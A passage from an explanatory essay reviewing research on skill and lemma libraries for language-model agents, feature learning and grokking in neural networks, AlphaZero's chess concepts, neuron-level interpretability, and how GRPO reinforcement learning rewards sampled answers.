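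LEGO-Prover, also from 2024, builds a library of lemmas as it turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that Isabelle, a proof-checking program, can verify. One component, the Prover, lists lemmas that might help, rewrites the English proof step by step, retrieves lemmas from the library, and writes the formal proof. If Isabelle rejects it, the Prover can try again, up to 100 times per problem. Meanwhile, the Evolver tries to prove the lemmas the Prover listed and rewrites old lemmas to make them more widely useful. LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas in its original tests, and its developers credited the library for the system's high scores.

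TroVE, from the same year, builds a library of Python functions for mathematical word problems. It generates 15 solutions to each problem. Five don't use the library, five create a new function for it, and five import a function from it. It then chooses among the solutions by majority vote.

### Audits of reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether LEGO-Prover and TroVE reuse what they store. They searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for lemmas that appeared in more than one successful proof. Only 1,233 of the lemmas, about 6%, were ever given to the Prover in a successful attempt. One lemma appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. If matching by name alone counts as reuse, six lemmas were reused.

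The researchers also reran TroVE on 3,201 questions. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, and correct solutions reused two of them a total of three times. One tested for prime numbers and the other for perfect squares. AM needed a long chain of discoveries to reach primes, but a language model can write either test in a few lines.

Preventing reuse did little harm in tests of two systems, TroVE and LEGO-Prover. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues replaced TroVE's five import attempts with more attempts of the other kinds, and accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. They also built a version of LEGO-Prover that couldn't share lemmas between problems, and on a test of 12 problems it solved one fewer than the full system.

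In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) reran LEGO-Prover with newer models. With GPT-4o-mini, it produced 189 successful proofs over three runs. These reused no lemma word for word and only one by name, in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's automatic repairs then replaced. GPT-4o and o3-mini produced another 84 proofs with no reuse of either kind.

In 13 of the 189 proofs, the Prover copied a retrieved lemma exactly, and in 47 it used a retrieved lemma's name. But almost every lemma was useful for only one problem.

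LEGO-Prover's developers suggested that many lemmas help as examples to adapt, even if the Prover can't use them directly. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of a lemma someone would have to delete or replace to make it match part of a proof. Lemmas that the Prover had retrieved matched the proofs more closely than similar lemmas it hadn't seen, so it probably did adapt some of them. But the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that matched at least two proofs.

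This left LEGO-Prover's higher scores to explain. The original comparison gave it the same number of attempts as a simpler system called Draft-Sketch-Prove, which converts English proofs directly. But LEGO-Prover's attempts cost more, partly because the Evolver runs all the time in the background. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues put the difference at about 6 times with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times with o3-mini. When they gave both systems the same budget, the advantage vanished:

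| Model | Share of test problems used | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

When costs were matched, LEGO-Prover had between 4 and 17 attempts per problem, which might be too few for a library to become useful. The researchers therefore gave Draft-Sketch-Prove enough extra attempts to cost about as much as a full run of LEGO-Prover. Draft-Sketch-Prove still did as well or better with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers couldn't afford to run this full comparison with o3-mini.

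The audits are strong evidence about LEGO-Prover and TroVE, but weaker evidence about libraries written by language models in general. DreamCoder's tasks repeatedly needed the same abstractions, while competition mathematics problems may have few lemmas in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspected that TroVE's questions were too varied, and that Python's standard libraries already covered whatever the questions had in common. The models were also much weaker than current ones. A stronger model might be better at noticing that an old lemma applies, but it would also find it easier to prove the lemma again.

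### Self-written and human-curated skills

Commercial coding agents now use skills in a standard format, a folder containing an instruction file and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these skills help. Its latest version has 87 tasks from areas such as finance, cybersecurity and manufacturing, and a fixed program checks each result.

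Each task comes with human-curated skills. These have to give guidance for a whole class of tasks, and the benchmark's rules forbid file names, constants or commands that would give away the answer to a particular one. The agent isn't told which skills to use. In a separate test with three agents, the researchers compared these skills with ones that the models wrote for themselves:

| Skills available | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
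|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Self-written | 34.9% (−8.1) | 35.5% (−11.3) | 24.5% (−11.5) |
| Human-curated | 61.2% (+18.2) | 66.5% (+19.7) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Jiang and colleagues cite a much smaller loss of 1.3 points for self-written skills. That figure comes from the benchmark's first version, from February 2026, which used 84 tasks and tested self-written skills with five older models. The models' average score fell from 22.3% to 21.0%, with individual changes ranging from a gain of 1.4 points for Opus 4.6 to a loss of 5.6 points for GPT-5.2.

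The procedure also changed. In the first version, the agent was also told to write between one and five skill documents and then solve the task. In the later test, writing and solving were separate stages, and the agent was told not to solve the task during the writing stage. With Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver then had to find the skills for itself. Since the models, tasks and procedure all changed, the results don't show how much each change contributed to the larger loss.

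Li and colleagues examined some of the runs with the most extreme results. In 10 of 12 such runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the skills. An unread skill can't have misled the solver, so it doesn't explain why those agents scored lower than they did with no skills. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers note that some zero scores were measurement errors. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the self-written skills. The finding that these skills brought no benefit on average in either version is better supported.

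In one Claude Code run, the agent spent so long writing the skill that it never submitted a solution, although it had produced a correct one while preparing the skill. In another task, the agent had to calculate the mass of a scanned object. The skill gave the unit of measurement as millimetres, and the solver accepted this without checking, so its answer was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. (Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well.) In the clearest success for a self-written skill, the skill listed the faulty components of the app the agent had to fix, so it was closer to an answer key than to a reusable procedure.

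The human-curated skills often supplied a specific piece of knowledge. One task was to use river-flow data to identify monitoring stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The curated skill included the name of the distribution that US government hydrologists use, the log-Pearson type III, and instructions for computing it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

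The agents had probably encountered that distribution in pretraining, since it is standard in hydrology. If so, the skill extended what they could do by identifying which of many known methods to use. In the first version of the benchmark, curated skills added 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to how well pretraining covers each field, though they didn't measure the coverage. Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 27.7% with curated skills, while the larger Opus 4.5 scored 22.0% without them.

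In the latest results, tasks with four or more curated skills gained about 10 points, while tasks with one to three gained 18 or 19. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained less than one point. Other differences between the tasks may explain these results, but the pattern resembles symbolic search, where extra names make the search harder.

### Skills extracted from documents

The models in SkillsBench wrote their skills mainly from their existing knowledge. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five methods for turning code repositories and long documents into skills. Six models wrote skills with each method. A fixed model, MiniMax-2.5, then used the skills to attempt 187 tasks, with up to three tries at each.

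Without skills, it solved 13.8% of the repository-based tasks and 23.4% of the document-based tasks. With generated skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on the repository-based tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on the document-based tasks. Each method's overall score with a given author model is uncertain by about five points either way, so these differences are too small to show a reliable gain.

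Useful skills did exist for these tasks. Zhou and colleagues accepted a task only if an agent could pass it with a reference skill, which a model had written and then improved using feedback from test cases. The methods under test had no access to those test cases. In the terms used for symbolic systems, English could express a short enough solution, but the generators didn't find it without feedback.

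In another test, models wrote a whole library before they knew the tasks, which is closer to what DreamCoder's library has to do. On repository tasks, they did worse with these libraries than with skills written for a known task, and sometimes worse than with no skills. The models had to guess which details would matter later, and they often left out a constraint that a task depended on.

Automatic checks of how complete and well organized skills were did not reliably predict how useful the skills were. The SkillSeekers method had the lowest overall score on these checks but the highest average pass rates.

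### Testing a skill before keeping it

Papers on several systems from 2026 do report large gains from learned skills. Unlike the self-written condition in SkillsBench, these systems learn from the results of earlier tasks and test each skill before keeping it.

*SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) starts with the model's failures. In one example, the model had to decide whether a basketball team could sign two players in the same year. The first signing used up an exception to the league's salary cap, which barred the team from using certain other exceptions. The model judged each signing separately and wrongly approved both.

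A "teacher", which can be the same model with a different prompt, then sees the failed attempt and the correct answer and writes a short piece of advice called a patch. Here, the advice was to keep track of the team's salary and exceptions from one signing to the next. The system discards any patch that contains the answer, and the original model retries the task with only the patch to help it. If the model still fails, the teacher revises the patch, for up to three attempts in total. This produced a working patch for 88% of failures.

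The next step is to decide which patches belong together. Similar wording isn't enough, because two patches about the same topic may give conflicting advice. The system therefore tries an existing skill p on the new task x, and the new patch q on the old tasks that p covers:

```
compatibility = (1 if p solves x, otherwise 0, + number of old tasks q solves)
                / (1 + number of old tasks)
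```

Suppose the skill covers three old tasks. If the skill solves the new task and the patch solves two of the old ones, the score is 3/4. When the score is high enough, a model checks whether the skill and the patch work for the same reason. It then writes a more general skill, specifying when to use it, what to do and when to avoid it.

The system stores the new skill only if the model can solve every source task with it. If the skill works for only some of them, the system can test and keep a narrower version. In one set of legal problems, a skill grew from covering two source tasks to covering five. Three attempts to extend it to a sixth failed, so the system kept the version that covered five.

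Across six sets of problems, SkillCommit's skills raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score from 68.2% to 87.8% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's from 47.3% to 77.3%. Three of the six other skill-learning methods that He and Yang tested with DeepSeek left it with a lower score than it had without skills. Much of the benefit of testing skills comes from avoiding new mistakes. On problems about airline rules, SkillCommit and ExpeL each corrected 24 errors, but ExpeL also introduced eight new ones, while SkillCommit introduced none.

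The 45 basketball problems show what each check contributes:

| Version of SkillCommit | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 32 |
| Patches not tested or revised | 24 |
| Merged skills not tested on their source tasks | 22 |
| No compatibility grouping | 19 |
| No skills | 13 |

He and Yang don't report how much results vary between runs, and they don't give every rival method as much computing as it takes to build and use a library. The unequal computing matters because of LEGO-Prover's history. But SkillCommit spends its extra computing on earlier tasks instead of on more tries at the test questions, so that computing can't explain its gains as directly.

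*RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests skills while reinforcement learning is also changing the model. The training method has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the better attempts. Every five training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews recent successes and failures and can propose changes to a set of up to eight skills. Some attempts at each task then use the old set and others use the new one. Both groups of attempts use the same model on the same task, so a consistent difference in success must come from the skills.

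The system divides the attempts by Thompson sampling, so the set that seems better gets more of them. It keeps a running count of successes and failures for each set. Because old results say less about a model that has changed since, the counts shrink before each update:

```
successes  =  w × successes + new successes
failures   =  w × failures  + new failures
w          =  1 / (1 + n/M)
```

Here n is the number of new attempts, and M controls how quickly the old counts lose weight. If n equals M, they lose half of it. At the end of the trial, the system adopts the new skills only if their estimated success rate is higher.

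On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, a model with 4 billion weights scored 35.0% before training. Reinforcement learning without skills raised this to 75.3%, and ReSkill raised it to 89.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the skills, scored 79.2% by itself. ReSkill used no more attempts than ordinary reinforcement learning. It also required calls to Claude, but the comparison is still fairer than the one that originally favored LEGO-Prover.

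### New vocabulary or written-down knowledge

None of these libraries extends a model's span. A written skill works only if the model can already interpret the words in it, and the skill's name only abbreviates its full text, as in an explicit definition. Skills can also move between models. Qwen3.5-9B's average score rose from 36.9% to 69.6% when it used SkillCommit skills written by a larger Qwen model, which suggests that the skills didn't rely on concepts that only the larger model had.

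Skills can improve what a model can do, but this seems to depend on where their content comes from. In SkillsBench, models gained nothing on average from skills they wrote from their own knowledge. The skills that helped had other sources of information. Curated skills contained expertise that people had selected, SkillCommit used correct answers and the results of retrying old tasks, and ReSkill used rewards and a more capable skill author. In each successful case, the library contained information that the model using it didn't have or wouldn't have applied by itself.

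That information need not include any new concepts. In the basketball example, the model had the league's rules in front of it and presumably knew how to keep a running total, but it didn't know that it would make mistakes on this task unless it kept one. The patch recorded this in words the model already knew.

So far, these libraries are closer to a set of tested notes than to a vocabulary in which new entries build on earlier ones. In DreamCoder's library, by contrast, each function on the way from `filter` to sorting made the next one easier to reach. SkillCommit's general skills restate several patches as one instruction, but they don't call the patches or build further skills on them. LEGO-Prover aimed to produce lemmas that would support increasingly difficult proofs, but the audits found almost no lemma that helped with even a second problem.

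It isn't clear whether language models are bad at building this kind of library or have rarely needed one. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues propose a test that could help separate these explanations. Researchers would create problems from a known library to ensure that the problems shared reusable parts. If a model solved the problems but kept rewriting those parts, the cause would be the model or the system around it, not a lack of opportunities for reuse.

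## How neural networks learn features they were not given

SkillCommit's stored basketball advice worked because the model already had features for salaries, exceptions and running totals, or something close to them. Those features formed during pretraining without anyone writing them, starting from random weights and using a procedure that corrects only the final output.

### From a corrected output to a new feature

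Take a patch of two pixels, each bright (1) or dark (0), and a network with a single hidden unit:

```
output = max(0, a × left + b × right)
```

The network should give 1 when only the left pixel is bright and 0 otherwise. Its weights start at a = 0.3 and b = 0.2. After each example, gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's influence on the output:

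```
change in a = 0.5 × (target − output) × left
change in b = 0.5 × (target − output) × right
```

If the unit's total is negative, its output stays at zero however slightly the weights move, so neither weight changes. Here are the first four corrections:

| Example (left, right) | Target | Output | a afterwards | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.200 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.850 | 0.225 | −0.225 |
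| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.225 | 0.613 | −0.225 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.388 | 0.419 | −0.419 |

After ten more rounds of the same two examples, the weights are 0.97 and −0.97. The unit has become an edge detector, although no example included an instruction to compare the pixels.

In a network with hidden layers, backpropagation calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error, and the unit's incoming weights then change to reduce that error. If a unit affects many answers, the errors in all of them contribute to the changes in its weights. This is probably how NETtalk came to separate vowels from consonants, since the distinction helps it pronounce almost every word.

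AM also made small changes to its definitions, but it had to run each new definition to see whether the change helped. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight at once to reduce the error. It can do this because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, which is a numerical version of what Haase called a tight representation.

### Learning without new features

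A network can also learn while its features stay almost exactly as they were at the start. Let f(x; w) be the output for input x with weights w, and let w₀ be the random starting weights. If the weights don't move far, then

```
f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)
```

The term ∇f(x; w₀) is a list with one number for each weight, which is how fast the output for x would change if that weight changed. The list depends only on the input and the starting weights, so training can't alter it. It works as a fixed set of features, and training adjusts how much each one counts. A network is in the kernel regime if this formula holds throughout training. If the weights move so far that computing the list at the new weights gives different numbers, the network is learning features.

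Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that extremely wide networks stay in the kernel regime under a common choice of scaling. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of n hidden units and multiplies the total by 1/√n. If every unit changes by 1/√n in a helpful direction, the output changes by n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With a million units, each has to change by only 0.001, so its feature hardly changes. If the network multiplies the total by 1/n instead, each unit has to change by about 1 to change the output by 1.

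In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019), Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach showed that multiplying a network's output by a large constant can put it in the kernel regime, where its features barely change during training, even if the network isn't wide. The image classifiers they pushed into this regime did worse than ordinary ones, which suggests that changing features matters in practice.

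A wide enough network can fit its training examples in either regime, but the regimes differ in how they handle new inputs. In the kernel regime, the prediction for a new input x depends on its similarity to each training input x′. The measure of similarity, ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀), is fixed before training starts.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 70 + 60 = 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network quickly memorized those sums but got the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it started getting the others right too.

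The network received the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, with nothing to indicate that 18 comes after 17. This is a serious handicap in the kernel regime. With random starting weights, the similarity of two sums depends roughly on which symbols they share, so 3 + 5 is no more similar to 4 + 4, which has the same answer, than to 60 + 9. Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a learner that treats all symbols alike cannot do well in the kernel regime unless it sees at least a fixed fraction of all possible sums, no matter how many symbols there are. They also proved that some networks outside that regime can do well with a much smaller fraction.

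Nanda and colleagues worked out what their network had learned. It represented each number n by its position on several circles:

```
n  →  cos(2πkn/113), sin(2πkn/113)
```

The whole number k determines how many times the sequence 0, 1, 2, ..., 112 goes around the circle. In the main run, the network used the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its later layers then multiplied these waves together and combined the products, following the school formulas for adding angles:

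```
cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
```

Here A and B are the angles for the two numbers. The remainder takes care of itself, since an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero. Each possible answer c then gets a score, which in simplified form is

```
score(c) = sum over the five values of k of  cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)
```

The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1 and scores 5. With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, which is almost one full turn. But two of the other four circles give that answer negative scores, so its total is only about 1.4. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance collapsed, while removing the rest did no harm.

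The researchers supplied the 113 symbols, the layout of the network, its arithmetic operations, the correct answers and a penalty on large weights, which the network needed to get beyond memorizing. The network learned the circles, which frequencies to use and how to use the angle formulas. Different random starts lead to different frequencies, and Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some similar networks combine the circles by another method. So neither the task nor the layout fully determined the features.

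### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Language models train on human writing, so they can be expected to pick up human concepts. But AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess without seeing a human game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) describes what its designers supplied. The network's input is an 8 × 8 grid with 119 numbers per square, which encode the current position, the previous seven positions and details such as castling rights. For each square, the output covers 73 types of move, such as a knight's jump or a move of five squares along a diagonal. AlphaZero also had the rules of chess and a search procedure that looked ahead from each position.

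The network started with random weights and played against itself. Because the search looked ahead, it usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network learned to predict the search's choices and the results of the games, and the improved network then guided the next searches.

To find out what the network had learned, McGrath and colleagues used linear probes. A probe multiplies each number in a layer's activity by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers adjusted the weights until the total matched a human concept, such as whether the king is in check, as closely as possible. They tested the probe on positions not used in its training. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a handwritten evaluation formula, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves.

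In the journal version, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report that probes for many of these concepts did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network. The probes often continued to do poorly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. Most of the improvement happened in the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers. According to the earlier version, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on material (the total value of the pieces) early in training, and only later on subtler matters such as king safety and mobility.

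AlphaZero also moved away from some of the human concepts. As it grew stronger, its activity at first matched Stockfish's assessment of threats more closely, then less closely. A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network in an accessible form, but not that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

No layer of the network can contain information about a position that isn't already on the board. The locations of the pieces determine whether the king is in check, but working it out takes several steps. McGrath and colleagues say that the network makes such information available to a method with limited computing power, in this case a weighted sum. The learned features are therefore much like DreamCoder's library functions, in that they make some facts about the board very short to state but don't make any new facts expressible.

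### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They started from the sequences of moves that AlphaZero's search compared. If z is the activity of a layer after t moves, a concept is a list of weights v for which

```
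v · z(chosen sequence, t)  ≥  v · z(rejected sequence, t)     for every t
```

Many lists satisfy this, so the researchers took the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which tends to use few units. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.)

Most of these candidates were useless, and the researchers filtered them. They used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed. Next, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version that agreed with the final one on less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. In the examples they show, brief training on a concept brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach.

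The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In one late layer, activity from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the raw boards were about equally varied. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed another 27.1%. Because the test is relative, a concept that passed could still appear in human play.

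Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and attempted four new ones. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
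|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal gives the last score as 7 of 15. The 44% in the preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, fits 7 of 16.)

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 46%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still larger than chance would produce, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

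A bigger weakness is that the experiment with grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues checked that random positions from AlphaZero's games helped the student network less than positions chosen for the concept. They ran no such check with the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time.

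In one of the puzzles, the natural move puts White's bishop on e3. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster missed this combination. After studying the concept, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles, up from none. The concept looks more like a new abstraction built from familiar ideas than one that human players had no means of stating.

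### The same arithmetic throughout

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that any network has gone beyond its primitives. Every function in this section consists of multiplications, additions and a few fixed steps such as `max(0, ...)`. The choice of layout fixes the set of functions that training could produce, one for each setting of the weights. Formally, a LISP program is in the same position with its eight or so primitives. Shea's point about NETtalk concerned how a feature comes about, which doesn't enlarge the set of functions that the layout allows.

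A neural network's number of units limits its span. George Cybenko proved a version of the universal approximation theorem in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. According to the theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired, provided it has enough units. But any actual network has a fixed number. If it has one input and a single layer of n `max(0, ...)` units, its graph consists of straight lines with at most n bends. The graph stays straight after the last bend, so it can't follow a wave indefinitely. Similarly, the toy language without recursion could express `length` only up to a cap.

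Extra layers make some functions much cheaper. Matus Telgarsky used a function like this one in 2015:

```
t(x) = 2 × max(0, x) − 4 × max(0, x − ½)
```

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output back into t doubles the number of straight pieces. Twenty layers with two units each therefore produce 1,048,576 pieces, while a single hidden layer would need over a million units. `d20` achieved the same saving with its chain of doublings.

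The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find a suitable setting. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah trained networks to tell whether a certain hidden subset of the positions in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. A network of modest size can express any such rule. But gradient descent makes almost the same corrections whichever subset is correct, so the corrections contain hardly any information about it. With strings of 30 digits, the networks did no better than guessing.

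The two-pixel network could learn its edge detector because even half of the detector reduced the error. With the hidden subset, knowing some of the positions doesn't help until the network knows all of them. Whether a network can learn a feature therefore depends on whether partial versions of it reduce the error, just as the search for `sort` depended on having a reason to keep `smaller`.

### When networks stop forming features

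A neural network forms new features by changing weights it already uses, whereas a library can add a function without disturbing the old ones. Long training can reduce the network's ability to form new features. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a model with no hidden features achieves. The researchers measured how well the network learned each new task, so forgetting earlier tasks does not explain the drop.

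The damaged networks had many units whose output was zero for every input. Gradient descent does not change such units, as in the two-pixel example. Other units had become duplicates, and the weights had grown large. Dohare and colleagues argue that random starting weights give a network a variety of rough features to improve, and that ordinary training provides these only at the start.

To keep a network able to learn, continual backpropagation estimates how much each unit contributes to the next layer and occasionally gives a few of the least useful units new random incoming weights. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that they don't disturb the output at first. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of tasks.

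Researchers have since found other remedies for plasticity loss. Clare Lyle and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, traced it to several separate causes and got good results by keeping each layer's activity on a standard scale while penalizing large weights. J. Fernando Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks*, reset individual weights instead of whole units, which worked better in small networks and in those with standardized activity. So plasticity loss is not an inherent limit of neural networks, but a self-improving system that trains for a very long time may need a remedy like these, all of which people provided.

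### Whether a neuron is a word

AM's concepts each had a name and a definition, so Lenat could count them. A network's concepts are harder to count because researchers disagree about where one ends and the next begins. Anthropic (2023) argued that the single neuron was the wrong unit of analysis, since many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Many researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the patterns.

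Several groups returned to studying individual neurons in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

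Cammarata also watched neurons change during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Its later meaning developed by association, because the abbreviation and the phrase call for similar predictions, whereas `third` in the toy language is just a combination of `second` and `cdr`. In image models of different sizes, Cammarata found that small networks had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. On this account, neurons in smaller networks represent broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things.

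Whether a neuron seems to mix unrelated things also depends on whether researchers look at what activates it or at what it adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the latter in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts, however, were usually spread over many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

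Even if each neuron has a clear function, a description of a model's computation may be long because the model uses many neurons at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

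Neurons also pass their results through the residual stream, a shared channel that carries information from one layer to the next. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in this channel even if they don't overlap in the neurons. A direction in a model's activity can also have more than one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single pattern that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activity at four different strengths. Schut and colleagues assumed that each chess concept was one direction, so their method may have missed concepts that AlphaZero represents in some other way.

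If neurons keep stable functions, researchers can check whether later training creates new functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base models and concluded that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had learned in pretraining. This fits the view that later training draws on a fixed set of features from the base model. But the fine-tuned models had been trained to show particular hidden or unwanted behaviours, which may require fewer new features than long training on difficult problems.

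## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills that pretraining did not supply

In reinforcement learning, nobody shows the model a solution, so it must build any new skill from its own attempts. This makes reinforcement learning stricter than the fine-tuning that Shone and Dunlap studied as a test of whether a model can gain skills that pretraining did not supply.

### Why training can reward only what the model samples

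In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the method compares it with the rest of the group:

```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the weights don't change.

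If a base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of answering a problem correctly, a training run that samples 100,000 groups of eight answers has about a 0.08% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so in principle it could write any text that fits its maximum length, although in practice many systems exclude the least likely tokens when sampling. But the base model's probabilities determine which solutions reinforcement learning can find and reward, and this is the main reason to think that pretraining fixes a new vocabulary.

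However, this argument is incomplete, because rewarding one answer changes weights that the model also uses for other answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time, so it has one chance in ten billion of solving the problem. On two-step problems it succeeds 1% of the time, so about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. If training on those problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time, even though training never rewarded a ten-step solution. The two-step problems help the model learn to solve the ten-step problem, as `smaller` and `least` helped with `sort`.

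### Measuring what a model can solve

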